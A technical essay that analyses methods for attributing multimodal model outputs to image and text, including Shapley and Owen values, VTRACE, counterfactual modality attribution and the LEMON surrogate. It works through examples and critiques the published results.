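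| | Each umbrella superpixel | Photograph | Question | Photograph if p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit Shapley values, added up | 1/(p + 1) | p/(p + 1) | 1/(p + 1) | 0.80 |
| Each modality as one player | none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Owen values | 1/(2p) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that Owen values always add up to the group value, while ordinary Shapley values may not. A method can have this property and still divide the credit badly. For example, the two-step Shapley value, which they also describe, scores each unit within its own group and then divides the rest of the group value equally. In the umbrella model, the photograph alone produces nothing, so all 50 superpixels would get 0.01 each, including those that show only sand.

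Owen values take many more queries than group values. Exact values for the eight words take 512 queries, because each of the 256 word masks is run once with the photograph and once without it. Exact values for the 50 superpixels would take 2^51 queries, about two quadrillion, so in practice an explainer has to sample. Every sample still keeps or removes at least one modality completely. Masks without the photograph get half of the weight in a word's Owen value, whereas coin tosses over a flat list almost never produce them.

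### When sums and group values agree

Any model's outputs can be broken down into joint effects, known in game theory as Harsanyi dividends. The joint effect of a set of units is the part of their output that no smaller set among them explains. Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, work out what share of each joint effect a group receives under different rules. If t units produce the effect and q of them belong to the photograph, the photograph gets

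- q/t if the user adds up Shapley values
- 1/(t − q + 1) if the photograph is one player and every word remains a separate player.

These shares are equal only if (q − 1)(t − q) = 0, which means the effect either involves just one superpixel or lies entirely within the photograph. Otherwise, adding up gives the photograph a larger share of the effect.

If the question is also a single player, an effect within one modality goes entirely to that modality, and an effect that involves both is split in half. Summing the scores of individual superpixels and words gives the same result whenever the effect involves equal numbers of each. The sums are therefore exact for a model whose only interactions between modalities are between one superpixel and one word. They are wrong when, for example, four superpixels have to combine with one word. Such interactions are probably common, since an object in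 a photograph often covers several superpixels while its name is a single word.

Merging the pieces of only one modality at a time can produce scores that do not add up to the change in the model's output. In the umbrella model with p = 4, the photograph gets 1/2 if only its superpixels are merged, and the question gets 1/5 if only its words are merged. These scores total 0.7, but the output rises by 1.

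The choice between adding up individual values and valuing a group as one player depends on what share a group of c players should get in a game where all n players are necessary. In *The Shapley Group Value*, Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018) prove that the answer 1/(n − c + 1), together with three other requirements, leads to the value of the group as one player. With the answer c/n and the same three requirements, the only possible rule is to add up the individual values. They compare the first answer to a vote that needs everyone's consent, where each party has the same power however many seats it holds. This answer seems better for a photograph, because the number of pieces it is divided into is a setting in the segmentation program.

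Tabular data has the same problem. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) describes a credit model that uses income and two counts of late payments, one for short delays and one for long ones. The example applicant has no short delays and 40 long ones, and either the long delays or the income alone would raise the predicted risk from almost 0 to almost 1. The Shapley values of the two payment counts add up to 1/2. A bank could record the same information as the total number of late payments and the number of long delays. Any of the three features would then be enough alone, so each gets 1/3 and the payment counts add up to 2/3. When the two payment counts are treated as one group, the group's value is 1/2 in both cases.

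Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the sum of the feature values in each group equals the group's value if the model is additive across independent groups. They also give an example in which this agreement depends on how the explainer fills in missing features. The model's output is B × C, where A and B form one group and C forms the other. All three features average zero, and C is independent of A and B. If the explainer fills in a missing B without regard to A, both methods give each group half of the product. If it predicts B from A, summing the feature values moves one-sixth of (predicted B × C) from the first group to the second. The group values stay the same because A and B are always present or missing together.

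A similar shift could occur when a generative model fills in a hidden patch from the patches around it. Removing the whole photograph avoids this because no surrounding patches remain, although a generator that also receives the question could still recreate the umbrellas.

### Separating the interaction

Group values don't depend on the segmentation, but very different models can have the same group values. The photograph and the question each get 1/2 whether the model needs both modalities, either one is enough, or each contributes half.

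The separate and matching models from earlier show the same problem. The separate model adds ½ for two visible patches and ½ for two words. The matching model adds ½ for each patch that appears together with its word. Each group's value is again ½ in both models. Kępczyński and Skibski use a game with the same structure to argue for a different rule, the Union Shapley value. It removes the members of a group one by one and adds up each member's Shapley value just before it leaves. The photograph gets ¼ in the separate model and ½ in the matching model, where removing it lowers the output more. But the scores for the photograph and the question add up to only ½ in the separate model, so they are better for ranking groups than for dividing up an output.

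The four queries contain enough information to tell all these models apart. The Shapley–Taylor split, which Hasić and colleagues use for two modalities, keeps the interaction as a separate score. Writing v for the model's output with the modalities in brackets present, it gives

photograph: v(photograph) − v(neither)

question: v(question) − v(neither)

interaction: v(both) − v(photograph) − v(question) + v(neither)

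For the probabilities at the start of this section, the scores are 0 for the first modality, 0.35 for the second and 0.50 for their interaction. Adding half of the interaction to each modality's score gives the ordinary Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.60. In the same order, the scores are ½, ½ and 0 for the separate model and 0, 0 and 1 for the matching model.

The model that needs the word and all p superpixels also gets scores of 0 for the text, 0 for the photograph and 1 for the interaction, because neither modality raises the output on its own. These scores are accurate, but a user who looked only at the photograph's 0 might conclude that the model ignored the photograph. That score measures only what the photograph adds to an empty input. Removing the photograph from the full input lowers the output by the sum of the photograph's score and the interaction, which here is 0 + 1 = 1.

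Hasić and colleagues take absolute values before converting the scores to percentages, and note that this hides the signs. If either modality alone is enough, the scores are 1, 1 and −1, so each gets a third. Scores of 1, 1 and 1 would give the same percentages, but they describe a model that benefits from combining the modalities.

### The limits of four queries

Removing a whole photograph is a drastic change, and a user may care more about small ones. For example, someone who wants to know whether the answer depends on a red towel in a beach photograph can't find out by removing the whole photograph.

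The altered input may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Many current models accept text without an image, and failed uploads produce such inputs in ordinary use, but a classifier trained only on complete pairs may give erratic outputs when half of its input is blank. LIME averages over many strange inputs, whereas here each output comes from a single query. In the example, if replacing the photograph with a grey rectangle lowered the probability from 0.40 to 0.20 for some irrelevant reason, the photograph's Shapley value would rise from 0.25 to 0.35. Repeating the queries with a blurred or unrelated photograph would reveal such a problem.

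The scores also don't show which parts of a modality the model relied on. The photograph could score 0.25 whether the model used the umbrellas, the towel or a watermark.

### Rescaling token scores with VTRACE

VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, combines scores for whole modalities with scores for individual tokens. It is designed for vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Tracing the Evidence* found that existing methods ranked punctuation and the letters of answer options above relevant parts of the image. In one example where a model correctly counted two dogs, two existing methods had no image patches among their ten highest-ranked tokens, while VTRACE had seven.

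The token scores come from inside the model, so VTRACE as a whole is not a black-box method. It uses attention weights and internal representations to estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later one, after subtracting the average contribution of the token's modality. It then adds up all the indirect paths, such as from an image patch to a word in the reasoning and from there to the answer. If W is the table of direct contributions, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, the total over all paths is

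W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because tokens can only influence later ones. In one photograph, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by its direct contribution, 51st when the researchers traced only the strongest path, and second when they included all paths.

The final step is the rescaling described earlier, which needs only the model's output probabilities. VTRACE masks the image, the text and then both with padding tokens. Call the resulting drops in the log-probability of the original response D_image, D_text and D_both. The image's Shapley value is

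½ (D_image + D_both − D_text)

and the text's value is the same with the two modalities exchanged. Suppose the drops are 6, 8 and 10. The Shapley values are then 4 for the image and 6 for the text, so the image should have 40% of the total. If the image tokens' scores add up to 1 and the text tokens' scores to 9, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 6, which makes the totals 6 and 9.

To test the rankings, the researchers removed the highest-ranked tokens first and tracked how quickly the response became unlikely. They also ran a test that restored the highest-ranked tokens first. The table shows how the results changed when they left out one step of the method, with image and text tokens ranked together.

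| | Removing tokens (lower is better) | Restoring tokens (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.187 | 0.610 |
| Without rescaling | 0.200 | 0.602 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.273 | 0.470 |

VTRACE did better than all seven methods it was compared with, but most of its advantage seems to come from the indirect paths. Rescaling helped only slightly, even though the test suits it. Both measure how likely the original response is after parts of the input are removed. When the researchers ranked only image tokens, rescaling made no difference, as expected, because it multiplies all image scores by the same number.

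VTRACE identifies evidence within each modality, which the four queries alone cannot do. But the combined ranking depends on the number of tokens. If 176 image patches share 40% of the total and 30 text tokens share 60%, the average patch has 0.23% and the average text token has 2%. A user who reads only the top of the list may still see mostly text.

The padded input is also unnatural, so VTRACE doesn't address that objection. If either modality's Shapley value is zero or negative, VTRACE skips the rescaling and keeps the original scores. This happens, for example, when the response becomes more likely without the image and the text accounts for the whole drop.

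### Counterfactuals instead of blanks

Hasić and colleagues address the unnatural inputs directly. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), does not compare the input with a blank. It compares it with a counterfactual, a similar image and text for which the model predicts a different class. CMA finds counterfactuals with two diffusion models, which are generators that learn to restore damaged images or text:

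1. The text generator proposes replacements for individual lines or sentences. The search favours plausible replacements that make the original class less likely.
2. The image generator adds noise to the image and removes it again, either everywhere or within a small window. CMA develops several versions at once and favours those that make the original class less likely.
3. CMA accepts a candidate if the predicted class changes and stays changed when the generator redraws the image several times.
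4. It keeps the accepted candidates closest to the original and queries the model with all four combinations of original and counterfactual image and text.

CMA then applies the Shapley–Taylor split to the log-odds of the original class and averages the results over the counterfactuals it kept. CMA needs the model's class probabilities but no access to the model's internals.

CMA's edits show which evidence mattered. One test classifier labelled a handwritten 7 as 0 because it had been trained to associate a small marker in the corner with 0. Removing the marker changed the prediction to 7, while editing only the text left it at 0.

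On the digit classifiers trained to use a single modality, CMA gave that modality the larger share for every input, with averages of 87.7% for the image and 88.5% for the text. In the tests with planted shortcuts, CMA compares an input's three scores with those of a reference set and flags the input if its scores are unusual. The table gives the AUROC for this task, which is the probability that a prediction based on a shortcut looks more unusual than an ordinary one. For location, the table gives the area of overlap between the planted shortcut and the region the method identified, divided by their combined area.

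| | CMA | InterSHAP | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting shortcuts, digits | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.808 |
| Detecting shortcuts, radiology | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Locating the corner marker, digits | 0.97 | none | 0.56 |
| Locating the planted line of text, digits | 1.00 | none | 1.00 |
| Locating the hospital marker, radiology | 0.84 | none | 0.15 |

InterSHAP detected shortcuts as well as CMA did, without generating counterfactuals. CMA's advantage is therefore in locating shortcuts, which InterSHAP cannot do because it scores whole modalities.

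The detection tests were small, and the shortcuts were rare by design, at 2% of the digit data and 6% of the radiology data. A shortcut that affects half of a model's predictions would not look unusual. When the researchers flagged inputs that ranked in the most unusual 10% compared with the reference set, they caught every image shortcut but only 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. With a 20% cutoff, they caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts, and the false alarm rate was 4.4% for digits and 6.7% for radiology.

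CMA's scores depend on which counterfactuals it finds. If a counterfactual leaves one modality unchanged, that modality and the interaction both score exactly zero, regardless of the model. For the model that needs both an umbrella and the word "umbrellas", a counterfactual that removes only the umbrella gives the photograph 100%, one that changes only the word gives the question 100%, and one that blanks both inputs gives the interaction 100%. Averaging over several counterfactuals helps only if they differ in which modalities they change. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the search treats the two modalities differently: the classifier influences which text edits the search proposes and keeps, but only which image versions the search keeps.

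They also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. In the third of cases with the shortest descriptions, the image's share was 41.8% and the text's was 29.8%. In the third with the longest, the image's share was 16.1% and the text's was 52.7%. They conclude that CMA correctly measured a shift towards text. This is plausible, since a longer description contains more evidence, but nobody knows the correct shares for this model. A longer text also gives the search more sentences to edit, which could raise the text's share without any change in how the model works.

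CMA partly answers the objection about unnatural inputs. The counterfactual image and text are each plausible, at least under the generative models that produce them, and are usually close to the originals. But two of the four queries pair the original input in one modality with the edited input in the other, and these may contradict each other, like an X-ray with another patient's notes. As Hasić and colleagues note, an edit can also change the prediction without being medically meaningful. The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so they recommend it for audits instead of live use. VTRACE takes about a quarter of a second.

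### Judging whether an image and a text match

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that removing a modality makes no sense for the common task of deciding whether a sentence describes an image. Suppose the image shows a dog, the caption mentions a cat, and the model correctly reports a mismatch. Without the image there is still no match, so the model is still correct. A score based on lost accuracy would give the image no importance, even though the model had to compare it with the caption.

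Their argument concerns accuracy, but probabilities can have the same problem. If the probability of a match is 0.02 for the original pair and remains 0.02 when the image, the caption or both are removed, all three Shapley–Taylor scores are zero. A correct caption avoids this problem because the probability is high only when both the image and the caption are present, so the interaction receives nearly all of the total score.

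Removing pieces can work better here because it can show which word conflicts with the image, while removing the entire caption cannot. For example, if the caption is "a cat on a sofa" but the image shows a dog on a sofa, masking "cat" may raise the probability of a match.

VTRACE does not solve the problem, because if the response "no" is just as likely without the image, the drops in likelihood are close to zero and the ratio between the two modalities' values is mostly noise.

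CMA could in principle capture the comparison between image and caption, because its counterfactual would have to be a matching pair, but Hasić and colleagues did not test it on this task. The scores would depend heavily on the edit. CMA would attribute the mismatch entirely to the image if the search turned the dog into a cat, and entirely to the caption if it changed "cat" to "dog". If the search changed both to a horse, the image and the caption would each score 1, with an interaction of −1. Each result is correct for its own edit, and the task gives no reason to prefer one.

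## Building modality groups into the surrogate

Removing whole modalities gives a score for the photograph but not for the umbrellas in it. Qin and colleagues designed LEMON (Local Explanations via Modality-aware OptimizatioN) to give both kinds of score from a single fit, as an alternative to LIME's flat feature space, which they criticize.

LEMON keeps most of LIME's procedure, including the linear surrogate, which still has 59 numbers for the beach example. It differs mainly in its kernel, which measures distance separately within each modality, and in its fit, which includes a penalty that can drop a whole modality at once.

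### Distance within each modality

For each mask, LEMON calculates the share of superpixels removed and the share of words removed. It divides each share by its interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles across all the sampled masks. It then averages the two results into a single distance D, and the sample's weight is

weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

where σ is the median of D over the samples. A typical mask therefore has a weight of about 0.37.

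If LEMON used the shares directly, removing all eight words would count as the same distance as removing all 50 superpixels. Dividing each share by its interquartile range partly offsets this equal weighting. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each unit, the share of superpixels removed varies less from mask to mask than the share of words removed, because there are more superpixels. The interquartile range is then about 0.08 for the photograph and 0.25 for the question, so removing the whole photograph counts as about three times the distance of removing the whole question.

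| Kernel | Weight if only the question is missing | Weight if only the photograph is missing |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, default | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Shares without rescaling | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| LEMON, default | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| LEMON, start of the optional search | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The last row refers to an option that searches, for each prediction, for how much each modality should count in D. The search starts from values that favour the modality with the smaller interquartile range. Since LEMON has already divided by that range, this counts the same difference twice and makes the starting weights almost identical to LIME's. The search then tries nearby values and keeps those that give the best fit on held-out masks without concentrating the weight on too few samples.

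Coin tosses hardly ever produce the masks in the table. About two-thirds of the masks they do produce would have LEMON weights between 0.27 and 0.47, so the masks count fairly equally in the fit. Before any penalty is applied, the coefficients should therefore be close to the average effects that LIME estimates with a wide kernel.

### The sparse group lasso

The Lasso can set single coefficients to zero. A related method, the group lasso of Yuan and Lin, can remove a whole group of coefficients, but it normally keeps every coefficient in the groups that remain. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, combined the two penalties so that a fit can drop both groups and single members. LEMON uses this combination, with modalities as the groups. It minimizes

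(1/2N) Σ weight × (output − surrogate)² + λρ Σ |bⱼ| + λ(1 − ρ) Σ τₘ‖bₘ‖

The first sum runs over the N masks, the second over all units and the third over the modalities. The term ‖bₘ‖ is the Euclidean norm of the coefficients in modality m. The parameter λ sets the overall penalty strength, and ρ, between 0 and 1, divides it between the unit and group penalties.

A penalty on the norm of a group's coefficients can remove a whole modality because of the norm's shape. The absolute value |b| has a sharp corner at zero, so penalizing it sets a coefficient to zero if that coefficient barely improves the fit. Liang, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain in *sparsegl* that the norm has such a corner only where all the coefficients in the group are zero. The group penalty therefore removes either all of a group's coefficients or none of them.

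The group weight τₘ is the square root of the number of units, multiplied by a correction for how much the units vary across the masks. When the masks are drawn by coin toss, the correction is the same for every modality, so the weights are proportional to 7.1 for the photograph and 2.8 for the question. The square root is a sensible choice if the aim is to filter out noise, because the norm of random coefficients grows with the square root of their number. Without the weight, a large irrelevant group would be harder to remove than a small one.

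LEMON also rescales the masks so that every unit has the same variance, so its coefficients measure the change in output per standard deviation of a unit rather than the effect of switching the unit on. When coin tosses set the masks, this halves all the coefficients and leaves their proportions unchanged.

### Dropping a weak modality

When the units are uncorrelated and on the same scale, as they nearly are with many random masks, Friedman and colleagues give a direct formula for the solution. It has two steps:

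1. Move each coefficient towards zero by λρ, and set it to zero if it was smaller than that.
2. Calculate the norm of what remains in each group. If it is below λ(1 − ρ)τₘ, drop the group. Otherwise, shrink all its coefficients by the same percentage, so that the norm falls by that amount.

Suppose a small input has four superpixels and four words, with λ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and sample weights that average 1. The unit penalty is 0.10, and the group penalty is 0.10 × √4 = 0.20 for each modality.

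| | Photograph | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients without penalties | 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.18, 0.16, 0.05, 0.02 |
| After the unit penalty | 0.40, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.08, 0.06, 0, 0 |
| Norm | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| After the group penalty | 0.24, 0.18, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The Lasso alone would have kept two words, but the group penalty removes the whole question because the remaining norm of 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.20.

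The penalties reduced the question's share of the total absolute coefficients from 30% to zero. A user who sees a score of zero cannot tell whether the model ignored the question or the penalties were so strong that they removed a modest but real effect.

The surviving coefficients are also too small, at 0.24 and 0.18 instead of 0.50 and 0.40. LEMON can correct this with an optional last step that refits the selected units by ridge regression. The penalties then affect only which units remain, and the coefficients come from the same kind of regression as LIME's.

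### How much the group penalty does

In the visual question answering experiments, Qin and colleagues chose ρ = 0.9 by a grid search on held-out data, which makes the group penalty a tenth of λ. If the small example used the same ρ, with λ adjusted to keep the unit penalty at 0.10, the group penalty would fall from 0.20 to about 0.02. The question would stay in the surrogate, with coefficients of 0.06 and 0.05.

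The group weight partly offsets this. For a photograph with one nonzero coefficient among 50 superpixels, the group penalty is 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71 times λ times the coefficient, and the unit penalty is 0.9 times the same product. But if all the coefficients are equal, the group penalty is exactly a tenth of the total penalty.

The difference matters for a photograph that the model ignores. Suppose its 50 coefficients are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.013, the earlier estimate for 1,000 masks, and λ is 0.02 on the same scale. With ρ = 0.5, the group penalty would normally remove the photograph. With ρ = 0.9, it would typically stay, and about eight of its superpixels would look relevant.

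The value of ρ makes no difference for a modality whose evidence is spread evenly. The unit penalty takes λρ off each coefficient, and the group penalty then drops the modality if what remains is below λ(1 − ρ). Together, they drop it whenever the original coefficient is below λ. In the earlier example, every superpixel has a coefficient of 0.008, so a λ of 0.01 removes the whole photograph, just as the ordinary Lasso did.

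Dividing the coefficients into two or three groups also leaves the method few groups to select from. Friedman and colleagues demonstrated it on ten groups of ten predictors, about half of them irrelevant, where finding the useful groups is a nontrivial task. In LEMON's tests on images and questions, most explanations seem to have kept both modalities. Qin and colleagues cite the high coverage of each modality as evidence that their explanations are not short because one was dropped. But this also suggests that the group penalty rarely removed a whole modality, which is the effect that distinguishes it from the Lasso.

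### The modality score is still an aggregate

Qin and colleagues write that their fit produces both levels of explanation "without requiring multiple surrogates or posthoc aggregation". It does need only one surrogate, but it avoids post-hoc aggregation only in selection, where the fit itself can determine whether a modality appears at all. The modality's score is still computed after the fit, as the norm of its coefficients, and a user could do the same with LIME's coefficients.

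The shares in the clinical experiment are based on absolute coefficients instead, and the two formulas can disagree. If ten superpixels each have a coefficient of 0.05 and one word has 0.30, the norms are 0.16 for the photograph and 0.30 for the question. LEMON therefore ranks the question first, but the photograph's share is 63%. Both formulas still depend on how many superpixels cover an object.

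The penalties cannot add information that a linear surrogate lacks. The separate and matching models described earlier use the photograph differently, but a fit over all possible masks would return the same coefficients for both, because LEMON's kernel gives the two modalities the same weight when they have equal numbers of units.

Qin and colleagues describe LEMON as a first-order method and do not claim to measure interactions. They regard MultiSHAP, which scores pairs of patches and words, as complementary. Leaving interactions to a separate method is reasonable, but it limits what "modality contribution" can mean in their explanations.

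### Deletion faithfulness

The main test of LEMON measures deletion faithfulness. It removes the units of an input in order of importance, starting with the highest, and records how far the output falls. A good explanation should put the units that matter most at the top, so the output should fall early. The score is the average fall over all the steps:

AOPC = (1/K) Σ (original output − output after removing the top i units)

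The abbreviation stands for area over the perturbation curve. The index i runs from 1 to K, the number of steps, which Qin and colleagues set to 20.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses simple models to show that the score also depends on the black box. One linear model adds 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for its four features. Removing them in that order lowers the output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For a second model that adds 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies mostly on one feature.

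Interactions between features also change the range of possible scores. With four features in two pairs, the best possible score was 0.925 when the model needed both members of a pair and 0.60 when either was enough. In tests on short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the best possible score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. LEMON's scores for CLIP and LXMERT are therefore not comparable, especially since the models' outputs are on different scales. Comparing several explainers on the same model avoids this problem.

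The baseline remains a problem even then. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) tested more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the content used to replace deleted pixels. They also proved that the best ranking of features in a linear model depends on the baseline: it is by each feature's weight times its value when the replacement is zeros, and by the weight alone when random noise is added.

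LEMON and DIME used the same settings to divide and mask images in this comparison, while MM-SHAP used its authors' own. If the deletion test filled removed superpixels the same way as LEMON and DIME, it would have somewhat favoured those two methods. *Tracing the Evidence* runs a similar test on image and text tokens together, also in up to 20 steps, but it blurs image regions, so its results could differ for the same explanation.

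Negative coefficients are also a problem. LEMON defines a unit's importance as the absolute size of its coefficient, but deleting a unit with a large negative coefficient raises the output. In one published example, LXMERT wrongly answers "no" to a question about bad breath, and the explanation is for "yes", so most of the coefficients are negative. If the test deletes units in order of absolute size, an accurate explanation of such a case gets a low score.

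Most importantly for modality scores, AOPC evaluates only the ranking of units. It would be the same whether LEMON assigned 90% or 10% to the photograph, as long as the order of superpixels and words did not change.

### LEMON, DIME and MM-SHAP

Qin and colleagues compared LEMON with DIME and MM-SHAP, which also rank image and text units together. The table gives each method's averages, and the first row for each model includes standard deviations across examples. Stability is the rank correlation between repeated runs.

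| | DIME | MM-SHAP | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP** | | | |
| Deletion faithfulness | 1.28 ± 2.86 | 0.76 ± 2.53 | 1.10 ± 2.84 |
| Stability | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Units in the explanation | 21.6 | 25.2 | 20.0 |
| Reported model calls | 180,857 | 96,030 | 2,714 |
| Seconds | 61.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| **LXMERT** | | | |
| Deletion faithfulness | 1.41 ± 0.65 | 0.99 ± 0.48 | 1.37 ± 0.39 |
| Stability | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
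| Units in the explanation | 29.0 | 25.5 | 19.6 |
| Reported model calls | 263,610 | 103,622 | 5,126 |
| Seconds | 42.6 | 30.7 | 20.6 |

DIME was the most faithful on average for both models, with LEMON second. LEMON was the fastest and produced the shortest explanations, but it was the least stable of the three methods for CLIP and the second most stable for LXMERT.

According to the abstract, LEMON needs 35 to 67 times fewer model calls than strong multimodal baselines. This matches the results for CLIP, where LEMON needs 35 times fewer calls than MM-SHAP and 67 times fewer than DIME. For LXMERT, the ratios are 20 and 51. The abstract also reports a running time two to eight times shorter, but this applies only to the comparison with DIME. LEMON was 1.3 times as fast as MM-SHAP for CLIP and 1.5 times as fast for LXMERT.

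The call counts look doubtful. LEMON should make one query for each of its 800 masks, but the reported averages are several times higher. In all six cases, the standard deviation is about 57% of the mean. A counter that wasn't reset between examples would produce this pattern. Over 200 examples with c calls each, it would average 100.5c, with a standard deviation of 57% of that.

On this assumption, LEMON made 27 calls per explanation for CLIP and 51 for LXMERT. Those numbers would make sense if the program counted batches, since 800 masks fill 25 batches of 32, the batch size given for LXMERT. MM-SHAP would have made about 960 calls for CLIP and about 1,030 for LXMERT. If MM-SHAP handled one masked input per call, it would have processed only slightly more inputs than LEMON, which would fit their similar running times.

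This reconstruction may be wrong, but running time seems a safer basis for comparison than query counts. Either way, LEMON's advantage over DIME is easy to explain, because DIME has to run each masked photograph with many different questions. Whether LEMON needs fewer queries than MM-SHAP is much less certain.

The differences in faithfulness are small compared with the variation between examples. For CLIP, the standard deviation of LEMON's scores is more than twice their mean. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about a third would be negative for CLIP and almost none for LXMERT. A negative score means that deleting the supposedly important units raised the output on average.

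If there were 200 examples, DIME's lead over LEMON would be less than one standard error for both models, treating the methods' scores as independent. LEMON's lead over MM-SHAP would be about 1.3 standard errors for CLIP and almost nine for LXMERT. Comparing the methods example by example would be more precise, but Qin and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations. Their results suggest that LEMON is about as faithful as DIME with less computation. They give strong evidence that LEMON is more faithful than MM-SHAP for LXMERT, but not for CLIP.

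### Chest X-rays

The third experiment used CaMCheX, a model for detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays whose developers included two of the LEMON researchers. Its inputs were a frontal X-ray, clinical text and vital signs such as heart rate. Qin and colleagues explained findings to which the model gave a probability of at least 70%, and kept the 24 cases in which a radiologist had marked the finding's location with high certainty.

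They compared the eight superpixels with the largest positive coefficients with the region the radiologist had marked. Coverage is the fraction of that region inside these superpixels. Precision is the average fraction of each superpixel inside the region, weighted toward superpixels with larger coefficients. The shares are reported as means, and coverage and precision as medians.

| Finding | Cases | Image / text / vital signs | Coverage | Precision |
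|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 11 | 75% / 19% / 6% | 90% | 43% |
| Collapsed lung tissue | 5 | 63% / 31% / 6% | 100% | 24% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 5 | 83% / 12% / 5% | 100% | 63% |
| All cases | 24 | 68% / 26% / 6% | 97% | 41% |

LEMON usually highlighted the right area along with much of its surroundings. Large superpixels make high coverage easier to achieve, so the researchers also moved the radiologist's region to random positions and repeated the comparison. For an enlarged heart, the real position had clearly more highlighting than the random ones, but the difference was less clear for collapsed lung tissue.

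Agreement with a radiologist is encouraging but does not quite test the explanation. A model can reach the right diagnosis from the wrong evidence, and an accurate explanation of that model would then disagree with the radiologist. The comparison also covers only the image, so it does not check the three shares. A natural check would be to mask the X-ray, the text and the vital signs in turn and see whether the changes in output matched 68%, 26% and 6%.

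The remaining three cases were of edema, or fluid in the lungs. The overall averages imply that the text accounted for about two-thirds of the total in these cases and the image about a quarter. In one case, the word "edema" in the clinical text had a coefficient of 29.66, and the next highest word had 0.18. The gap is so large that the choice of aggregation formula hardly matters. A doctor might want to know that the model seemed to be repeating a suspected diagnosis from the notes, and deleting the word would be an easy way to confirm that the model relied on it.

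### The missing comparisons

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the modality groups. Qin and colleagues ran LIME on the image alone and on the text alone, but not on a single flat list of features from both. A direct test would use the same masks for LEMON and a flat surrogate, compute the same norm or share from each, and compare the results with the effect of removing a modality. Lowering ρ from 1, where the group penalty disappears, would show how much that penalty contributes.

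The introduction to *LEMON* also mentions a benchmark on synthetic data with known correct explanations, but the results do not include one. The experiment on whether fine-tuning changes the evidence CLIP uses is purely qualitative. LEMON appears to be the only published local surrogate that applies a group penalty to modalities, so no similar method has results that could fill these gaps.

Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) already provide a suitable test in *GridVQA-X*. They trained two copies of the same network to answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One copy learned to use the positions. The other learned from pictures in which all the red squares were on the side the question asked about, so it could ignore the circle and count red squares. It was always right on such pictures, but its accuracy fell to 49%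 when red squares also appeared elsewhere.

An explainer should distinguish the two networks. Belsare and colleagues found that DIME could not, because its heat maps were so diffuse that they covered the correct objects even for the network that used the shortcut. MultiSHAP located objects more precisely but also highlighted red squares on the wrong side. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut network's performance to interactions, which the researchers count as an error. That criticism seems too harsh, since matching the words "red squares" to red squares in a picture requires both modalities.

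They did not test LEMON. A linear surrogate could in principle pass the test, because the shortcut network should give almost no weight to the word "left" or to the blue circle, while the other network should depend on both. The test would not show whether LEMON's modality scores are right, because both networks use the picture and the question. Classifiers trained to use only one modality would be more informative about that.

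### Planned repairs

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that LEMON's explanations vary between runs and depend on the choice of units and masks. They propose using more masks, combining repeated runs, and stability selection, which refits the surrogate on many subsets of the samples and keeps the units it consistently selects. Stability selection could remove some of the noisy superpixels that the group penalty leaves in at ρ = 0.9.

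The value of the proposal to normalise coefficients within each modality depends on the formula. Dividing each coefficient by the sum of the absolute coefficients in its modality would make every modality's absolute total 1, so a photograph and a question would always get 50% each. Dividing by the number of units in the modality would give a mean, which falls whenever the photograph includes more empty background, such as sand.

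They also plan to balance the masks across modalities, which would address a more basic gap in the evidence. The earlier example model outputs 1 if any of ten patches of sand is visible. With coin tosses alone, its ten coefficients total only about 0.02. If half of the masks instead remove the whole photograph and the other half use coin tosses, the output is 0 in the first half and almost always 1 in the second. An unpenalised linear fit with equal sample weights would then give each of the 50 superpixels a coefficient of about 0.04, for a total of 1.9.

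The photograph would no longer seem irrelevant, but its total would be nearly twice the true effect of 1, and superpixels without sand would get as much credit as those with it. Adding a column that records whether any of the photograph is present would solve both problems in this example. The new column's coefficient would be about 1, and the superpixels' coefficients would be close to 0. LEMON has no such column because it uses modality groups in the kernel and the penalty, but not in the formula that predicts the output.
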